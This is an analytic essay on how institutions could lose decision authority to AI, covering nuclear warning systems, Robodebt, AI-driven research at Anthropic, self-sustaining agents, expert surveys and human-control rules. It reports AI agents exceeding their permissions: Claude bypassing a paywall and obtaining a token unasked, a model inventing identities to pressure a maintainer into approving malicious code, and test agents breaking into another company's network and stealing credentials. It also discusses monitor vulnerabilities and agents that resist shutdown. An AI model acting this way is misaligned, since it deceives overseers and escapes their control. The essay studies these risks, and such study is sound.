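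But an officer in the bunker might not have held effective authority, because they would have been cut off from every commander and dependent on the system for most of what they knew about the war above. Their position resembles that of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, except that the officer could not ask for more information. The officer could still have refused, as Petrov's example suggests, but would have had less information to base a refusal on than Petrov did.

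Soviet leaders handed over authority through Perimeter deliberately and conditionally. The reserve post could act only if they issued the preliminary command. The system may have helped people stay in charge before an attack, because leaders who were confident they could strike back later had less reason to act on a warning alone.

### Military AI and shorter decision times

Nuclear commanders may be losing the ability to wait before responding to a warning of attack. Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024, Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that it does not prove Russia prefers to launch on warning. If Russia adopted that policy in practice, a false alarm like the one in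 1983 would be much more dangerous.

AI mostly contributes to military decisions before anyone gives an order. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer report that AI now combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which cuts decision times from days to minutes. They want the US military to replace its large staffs with smaller ones built around AI, while keeping experts who can check recommendations and take over if networks fail. The US Defense Department funded their work, and Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI. Both organizations have an interest in adoption.

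Rickli and Knappe (2026) are more cautious in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*. They expect agents to play a growing part in intelligence, planning, logistics and decision-making, but in April 2026 they found that many real applications were still experimental and that agents were rather limited in effectiveness. The two accounts are compatible, because an army can let AI draw up plans well before it trusts an agent to carry them out. Agents have also improved quickly since then.

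AI can speed up military planning without weakening human control. Suppose a staff takes three days to prepare a list of targets, and the commander has one day to question it. If AI prepares the list in ten minutes, the commander could spend two days questioning it and finish about two days sooner. But if the enemy also plans in minutes, even one day may look like a dangerous delay, and the commander may get only ten minutes. The effect on human control depends on whether the time saved is used for review or for acting sooner, and competition favours acting sooner.

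The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people, warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to address. For high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear decisions, it recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people and machines work together. By contrast, in 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported a proposal by US experts to have AI control nuclear weapons. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College attacked the proposal, partly because it could cause an accidental launch.

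A less visible change could happen lower down, at Petrov's level. Several command centres assessed each Soviet alarm, so one centre could catch another's mistake. If every centre relied on the same AI assessment, they could all repeat its mistake, even though the organisation chart would still have several layers of human review. This protection could disappear without anyone giving AI launch authority. Simulated nuclear crises do not test for this, because the models in them acted alone.

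### Robodebt and Albania's AI minister

Governments have also let software make routine decisions that affect many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded the next year, looked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on actual income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. The agency then expected that person to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

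Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme sent out about 20,000 notices a week. Ministers and officials remained formally responsible, but authority over individual cases had passed to software, because a formula largely determined who had to repay money. People still controlled the scheme as a whole, since they had chosen the formula and kept using it despite legal advice that cast doubt on it.

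Recipients needed years to reverse the notices. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it announced refunds the following year. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Exchanges had cancelled the 2010 trades after one afternoon because they could see all of them at once, whereas each Robodebt recipient saw one notice and had to work out alone whether the error was theirs.

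Albania gave software the title of minister before the software had authority over public contracts. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on these contracts to keep them free of corruption. The decree covering the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with a person.

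Effective authority probably stayed with people too. Officials can write the criteria for a contract, choose the documents the system receives and change its instructions. Diella's title is therefore weak evidence that an AI system governs anything, and Robodebt decided far more without a title. A contract that Diella awarded against the government's wishes, and that no official could overturn, would be much stronger evidence.

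### From fixed software to general AI

Apart from Diella, the systems in these cases did narrow jobs by fixed rules. The cases are strong evidence that people can have every legal right to stop a machine and still fail to do so in time, but they are not evidence that a machine would resist. Nothing in Knight's router would have made it look for another route to the market if somebody had unplugged it, and it could not have found one. A general AI agent might look for a way around an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when it hit a credential problem and searched for a token.

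General AI could also have prevented some of these failures. An agent monitoring Knight's systems could have read all 97 emails before the market opened. A more capable selling program could have detected in 2010 that the buyers had gone. But faults in fixed software are easier to find afterwards than faults in an AI agent. The SEC identified the server, the function and the year in which Knight had moved the counter. When an AI agent makes a bad decision, investigators may have only its logs and its explanation, which could be wrong.

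People regained control in all the failures described here, but that partly reflects which cases become public. A crash or a wave of unlawful debts leads to an official investigation. If an institution slowly came to depend on a system that performed well, there would be nothing to investigate, so the public record probably contains too few such cases. The market failures also ended within an hour, too soon for people to lose the skills they needed to take over.

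The actions of general AI agents would be harder to reverse than trades. An exchange can cancel a trade because it keeps the record and has power over both sides. In one afternoon, an AI agent could move money, sign contracts and change code at a dozen organisations, and no single body could undo all of it. Institutions could still make some of these actions reversible by holding large payments for a day before they become final, or by adding a cooling-off period to contracts that agents sign. The delay would have to be long enough for somebody to notice the mistake. Knight's staff did not notice theirs in the 89 minutes between the first warning email and the opening of the market.

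## AI systems that do AI research or extend their own reach

When people ask them to, AI agents already open accounts for themselves, rent more servers, write better versions of their own code and start copies elsewhere, at least to some extent. Knight Capital's router could do none of these things. Any of them would be self-expansion if it happened without outside approval, but who has to approve depends on the action.

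| Form of self-expansion | Example | Who normally has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| More permissions | An agent gains access to another database | The database's owner or administrator |
| More resources | It gains money or computing power | Whoever holds the budget or rents out the machines |
| Better successors | It helps to design and train the next model | The developer's managers |
| More copies | It starts itself on further machines | Whoever controls the model's files and the machines |

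The evidence is strongest for permissions, since agents have repeatedly used credentials that nobody meant them to use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentions two cases in which Claude got around safeguards on access, or tried to. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, it requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. In a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent still needed the maintainer's approval, but an approval rule protects much less if the agent can deceive the person who gives approval.

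### Claude's share of AI research

Developers want better AI systems and pay to build them. An AI system that helps build its successor on a manager's instructions has outside approval, so this is not self-expansion. It would become self-expansion if the manager's approval turned into routine sign-off. Whether that happens depends partly on how much of the work AI does, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this.

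According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. This counts only lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude, and the rest includes automatically generated files as well as code written by people. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share was a few percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

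Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates that if researchers produce eight times as much code and it is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's useful output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. At the level Anthropic calls "AI leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level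 prompt and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated, the next level down, in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work ran entirely without people.

Claude did much of the work and also rated it, so any bias in how it judges its own contribution could affect the whole index. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If a quarter of the work was just short of "AI leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it into that category. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

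### METR's estimate and what Anthropic redacted

More code and more automated tasks do not necessarily produce better models sooner. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data.

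The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
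| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

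Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

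The acceleration in AI progress is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic used internally. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump.

Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. An unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review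 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Anthropic says people still have better research judgement than AI models. Models do much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so these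 results do not show how much faster a real training run would become.

Another of the company's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement, though its results depend heavily on which decisions the company selects. The company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, it would rate the model's suggestion higher in about 42% of cases.

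The speed test does not have this problem, because it measures how fast the finished code runs. But both tests give the model a fixed goal. Finding the most efficient way to answer a question shows little about whether the question was worth asking, or whether a company should build what the answer makes possible.

### Who decides what to train and release

None of these figures measures who makes the three most important decisions about a successor: what to train, how much computing power to give it and whether to release it. AI could lead 99 of a laboratory's 100 research tasks while people still make these decisions, or it could lead only 26, one of which settles the design of the next model. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes "AI leads" as the stage at which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as the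 direction of research, so the 26% could include a few decisions of this kind.

Anthropic says people still supply the goals and Claude remains much weaker at choosing them. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

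Managers at Anthropic thus seem to have kept formal authority over successors and a good deal of effective authority. Their effective authority could weaken if they depend on information from the systems they are deciding about. Suppose a research director must choose among three designs for the next model, and AI agents ran the experiments, analysed the results and recommended one. If nobody on the staff can check the analysis in time, the director is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A single remark proves little, but a director who knew that little about the work could give only formal approval.

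Faster research also gives people more reason to hand decisions to AI, because human decisions take up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project once took 80 hours of programming and 20 hours of human decisions. If AI makes the programming eight times faster, the project takes 30 hours, and the decisions take up two-thirds of the time instead of a fifth. Handing over those decisions as well would then save the most time. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. An engineer who spends as much time on review as in 2024 would have seven and a half minutes for an amount of code that used to get an hour.

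Automated systems now do much of the checking. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Another system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August, it blocked about 0.002%, or some 20,000, of more than a billion decisions. As IT之家 reports, a third system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. This could be a sensible use of scarce reviewers if the ranking is good, but people would learn of a problem only if an automated system ranked it highly.

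The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

The decision about computing power is probably the easiest of the three for people to keep, because every large training run needs computing power and its use leaves records. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But if METR is right that progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute, a fixed compute budget would limit the next model less than it once did. Outsiders have also not confirmed how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment.

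The company appears to believe that it could stop. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and says that one laboratory could pause alone immediately but would achieve much less. The two firms that would both rather keep human review face the same problem. Managers may have the power to refuse the next training run but still decide that they would lose too much by refusing.

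Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound and become harder to understand as models build their successors. Gaining a larger budget or another password does not carry this risk. If the current model also helped write its successor's tests, managers could approve a flawed successor because it passed flawed tests.

### Agents that pay their own way

An AI system inside a laboratory depends on the laboratory for money and machines. *Sovereign Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that agents could escape this dependence. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, summarises the report's distinction between two kinds of agent outside human control. A persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that can end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely.

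Minimal sovereignty requires an agent to keep itself running and revise its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, spread copies of itself, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hayum and colleagues write that if sovereign agents are not already possible, "they will be soon". They want developers to test for these abilities, and they want Congress to make anyone who releases such an agent liable for the harm it does.

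This use of "sovereign" requires less than final authority over an institution. An agent that paid for a single rented server could meet the minimal definition while having the final say only over its own continued operation and no power over anybody.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in Hyperdimensional, considers self-sustaining AI agents inevitable. He argues that businesses want agents that can work independently for long periods, and he uses a version of the instrumental convergence argument to explain why such agents would protect their money, credentials and copies. Even if one company trained its agents well, other developers might not. People could also give agents the goal of survival deliberately, and some well-resourced people have told Ball that they intend to release self-sustaining agents.

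The incidents so far support only part of this. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and entered the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. They stole passwords and access keys. But as Ball notes, they did not copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) or look for other machines to run on. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have switched them off. The incident is strong evidence that agents can take permissions, but no evidence that they can keep running independently of the company that hosts them. Hayum and colleagues cite similar cases at other companies as warning shots, but those agents also had narrow goals.

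Money may be the strongest limit. An agent has to pay for the computing power it uses, and Ball expects competition to push its earnings from ordinary online work down to what it needs to keep running. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy costs $10 an hour to run and earns $11, and that setting up another copy costs $1,000. Each copy can then pay for a new one after about 42 days, and one agent could become 256 within a year. If competition lowers earnings to $10, the number stays at one, and at $9 the agent soon runs out of money. The copies would also compete for work with one another and with agents that companies run openly and probably more cheaply.

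Crime could earn an agent more, which is partly why Ball worries about it, but it also gives banks, hosting companies and the police a reason to look for the agent. Ball is unsure whether there will be a few self-sustaining agents or vast numbers. The claim that they are inevitable is therefore much weaker than it sounds, since a handful of agents that barely cover their costs would make it true. Hermes likewise concludes that CNAS's framing of the threat goes beyond the evidence, though the recommendations would already be useful.

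Even then, the agent would need businesses to unknowingly rent it machines and accept its payments. Whether to serve an agent is their decision, and no developer can make it for them. Ball proposes lasting identifiers for agents, so that businesses could tell which ones answer to a person and cut off those that commit crimes, but opposes a complete ban because it would leave crime as the only way for such agents to earn money.

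A self-sustaining agent might also gain authority over other people's decisions by being useful. Ball expects some of these agents to offer productive work at very low prices. A grid operator that came to rely on one could still stop using it, though that might disrupt its operations, but it would have no vendor to call if the agent needed correcting.

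## Surveys, exercises and stated positions

Researchers have no past rate from which to calculate the chance that an institution will lose final authority to an AI system, so they ask informed people to estimate the risk, or put them in an imaginary crisis and record what they do. In late 2026, leading AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should hand over authority on purpose.

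### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 international experts, held in three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, members read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can change their answers. This removes disagreements that come from misread definitions, and anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

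For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated how likely the harm over the next five years was to reach each level of a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as authoritarian lock-in. They made estimates for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and for one with practical measures. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for the risk categories most relevant to a transfer of authority.

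| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including deception and self-proliferation | 21.5% | Over 10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 10% or less |
| Concentration of power | Over 10% | Over 10% |
| Loss of human agency | Over 5% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | Over 5% | 5% to 10% |

The five risks that the panel rated most severe included concentration of power but not loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual delegation. The experts therefore seem to have worried more about AI giving power to a few people than about people in general losing it to AI, which fits the objection that authority would pass to the owners of AI systems. They also expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition considerably, so they probably don't regard a race between developers as unstoppable.

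None of these figures is the chance of losing control, because a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if people kept full authority over every AI system. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, since authoritarian lock-in could be far worse than a million deaths. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which shows how much estimates depend on the outcome being forecast.

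The risks cannot be added together either. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without additional measures. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. More likely, the experts counted the same disaster under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would fit two of the categories.

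The panel considered AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and the general public most exposed to them. This resembles the version of the two-firm game in which the public bears the losses from the firms' mistakes.

### The survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked over 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares each respondent's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that respondent would accept. The idea comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead.

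Most respondents estimated the risk of catastrophe to be at least as high as the most they would accept. This does not mean they thought catastrophe likely. The majority would include someone who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 1%, but not someone who estimates it at 20% and would accept 25%. The respondents also preferred caution to speed and would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority.

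Respondents disagreed about whether anybody would notice a loss of control before it mattered, and about what form it would take. The first question is important because people cannot take back authority they don't know they have lost. Respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats. In the foreword, a retired US general and the institute's chief executive add that policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions while AI spreads through the sensing, warning and advisory systems around them, the level at which Petrov worked.

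A larger sample does not reduce bias if the organisers recruit people who already think alike, although the foreword presents the sample size as a guard against it. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, supported the survey. The two surveys are not fully independent, because Tkeshelashvili is also a contributing author of the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors sat on its panel. If most respondents to both surveys formed their views from the same few papers and incidents, their agreement would add little to that evidence. Mistakes can also spread within a Delphi panel, because its members read one another's reasons.

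### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

Exercises can show what people would lack in a crisis, which is hard to learn from survey percentages. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour game designed at RAND, a US research organisation. Games in this series have 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their careers and knowledge. In this one, they played senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president.

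The players first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, had no known motive, and controlled robots, drones and some systems that run water and power supplies.

Before the second briefing, players could not settle on a response because they did not know whom to act against. They favoured incompatible measures depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Retaliating against China, for instance, would not stop a rogue agent and could start a war.

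Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, even with the cause known, because the agents had spread so far. The government would have depended on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents' activity, and on private companies for people who understood AI. The president would have had formal authority to act but little of the information needed to use it.

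Players wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They also wanted a plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down. They said the United States had neither done the thinking needed to write such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

The exercises give no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario. The designers also decided how far the agents had spread, so the players' pessimism partly reflects that choice. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in summer 2026 were a much easier case because they kept running on the company's own computers. But the missing plan and backups matter beyond this scenario, since a government would need them against any attacker that had taken over its power supply.

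The game also gave players a briefing that told them control had been lost, which they would not get under gradual delegation. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that human agency could erode without a clear moment of loss. A different exercise could test for this by telling players that an AI system had run the grid well for ten years, then having them find out whether anyone could still run it without the system.

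### The case for deliberate handover

Some people think handing over authority would be right. The writer Scott Alexander makes this case in an essay that *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes and criticises. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably had good aims, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The argument is that such a system would know more than people and aim for what is good for them, so overruling it would usually make things worse.

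In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that some Anthropic employees hold a similar view, according to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of handover argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over other decisions that AI makes better would likewise be irrational or even unethical.

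The comparison works well for decisions that resemble driving. Cars make the same kind of trip millions of times, almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and a city can ban a faulty model the next day. But a decision about how a society should develop is made once, people disagree about what counts as success, and handing it over permanently would remove the means of correcting a mistake.

Alexander's condition is also very hard to meet. Before giving the system power, people would have to establish that it was fully aligned, mostly by testing it, and current models often identify a situation as a possible test.

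Some people who expect a handover do not want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was the best outcome left, though not a preferred one, and much better than everybody dying. Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) presents the argument as Ball's personal view, not OpenAI's.

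Supporters of handover are hard to count. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay, so the figure is probably more of an impression than a measurement. A proper survey would need separate questions on whether people expect a handover and whether they want one.

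### The case for human self-government

Teslo's main objection is about consent. A few companies could put an AI system in charge of everyone, and it is unclear when most of humanity would have agreed to this or what democracy would mean afterwards. Teslo also doubts that people could ever verify the system's benevolence, and thinks that even if they lived comfortably under it, they would have few ways to be useful to one another. The objection about consent would stand even if the system governed very well, because people can have a right to govern themselves without being the best at it.

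Boudreaux adds that agency lets people "set and pursue every other value that we care about". If people later wanted something different from what the AI system was providing, they would need its permission to change course. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) writes that machines could soon take over "key decision-making across global society". If so, people have limited time to settle the question themselves.

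Executives at rival companies have taken the same side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This is a stronger claim than Alexander's critics need, because it applies even to a system with good aims.

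These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. They appeared within weeks of Anthropic's stock market listing, and its rivals had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look extreme. Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately fear talk of handover will feed a public backlash. OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and supporting a limit that all companies must share requires little of a company until the others agree.

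The public may be much less divided than the industry. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, mentions recent polls that found substantial concern about AI and its data centres. But general concern about AI does not show which decisions people would let it make. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre might let an AI system read a medical scan but refuse to let it set a prison sentence, even if it made fewer mistakes than a judge. A useful poll would name the decision, state how well the system performs compared with people, and ask whether a person should be able to overrule it.

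### Lending authority that people can recall

A view between these positions is that people may lend authority to AI if they can take it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to this view. He said in February 2026 that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that they should stay in charge of many other decisions even if they make worse ones than AI would. After Mills's article appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes handing over governance but thinks that letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs would often be desirable.

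Williams does not believe the denial and considers support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Part of the dispute is about words. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who runs a coding agent has already given an AI system some power to decide. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of handing control to AI, including "Night Watchman" and "God". In political theory, a night-watchman state keeps order and leaves everything else to its citizens, so an AI system modelled on it would presumably have much less power than a god.

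Being able to recall authority makes lending it more attractive. In the grid operator's example, a free option to reverse the handover doubled its value. But that option is hard to preserve. Mowshowitz argues that, apart from not building superintelligence at all, every proposed alternative to handover is either worse or too unstable to last. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who gives as one reason that organisations that go along with advancing AI have tended to succeed, and so end up turning more of themselves over to it. A boss who lends authority for a year may find by the end that every competitor has handed it over permanently.

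In a proposal that Mowshowitz discusses, Boaz Barak suggests using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep well-behaved ones ahead of dangerous ones. He thinks this would fail on the present path because capabilities are growing too fast, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit on their growth. OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Both plans therefore depend on somebody being able to slow development, which no company has much reason to do alone.

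Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest for systems far more capable than people, which might talk their supervisors out of recalling them, and weaker for the agents that institutions use today. Recalling today's agents mostly requires what RAND's players found missing: knowledge of which machines the system runs on, backups that work without it, and a plan for shutting it down. A grid operator could check whether it still had all three by taking control back from the system for one weekend a year.

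## Rules that keep decisions with people

An institution that wants to be able to take authority back from its AI systems can set limits in advance on their irreversible decisions, their control of critical resources and their self-expansion. Shu and Wei want boundaries in these three areas, and governments and companies have already written rules for all of them. Some of these rules carry fines, while others rely on the organisation that wrote them to follow them.

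### Human control of irreversible decisions

The most famous rule of this kind is a one-sentence statement by US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping, who affirmed at their meeting in Peru in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The table compares their statement with three other rules.

| Rule | Key wording | Status | Who can enforce it |
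|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese leaders' statement, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, not a treaty | Nobody |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" | Law, but a statement of policy with no penalty | Congress, through budgets and hearings |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as reissued in 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal policy | The Pentagon |
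| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" | Law, with duties that start in December 2027 | National regulators, with fines |

The two nuclear rules cover only the last step. A president could order a strike, and officers could turn their keys, because of a warning and a list of options that AI systems had produced in four minutes. People would have taken every positive action that US policy requires but had little basis for refusing. Neither rule requires a second source of warning that doesn't depend on the same AI, the kind of protection that made the false alarm of 1983 less dangerous.

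The leaders' statement also does not define human control or provide for inspections, and neither government could easily check the other's launch software. The statement still has some value because a military planner who believes a rival has automated its launch decisions has a reason to do the same, and a public promise makes that belief a little less likely.

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons in general. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement, but it doesn't require a human decision for every strike, though people often think it does. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, so it is easiest to set aside in wartime, when the pressure to act at machine speed is greatest.

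Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring substantive review. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

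These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems in listed uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Military systems are exempt.

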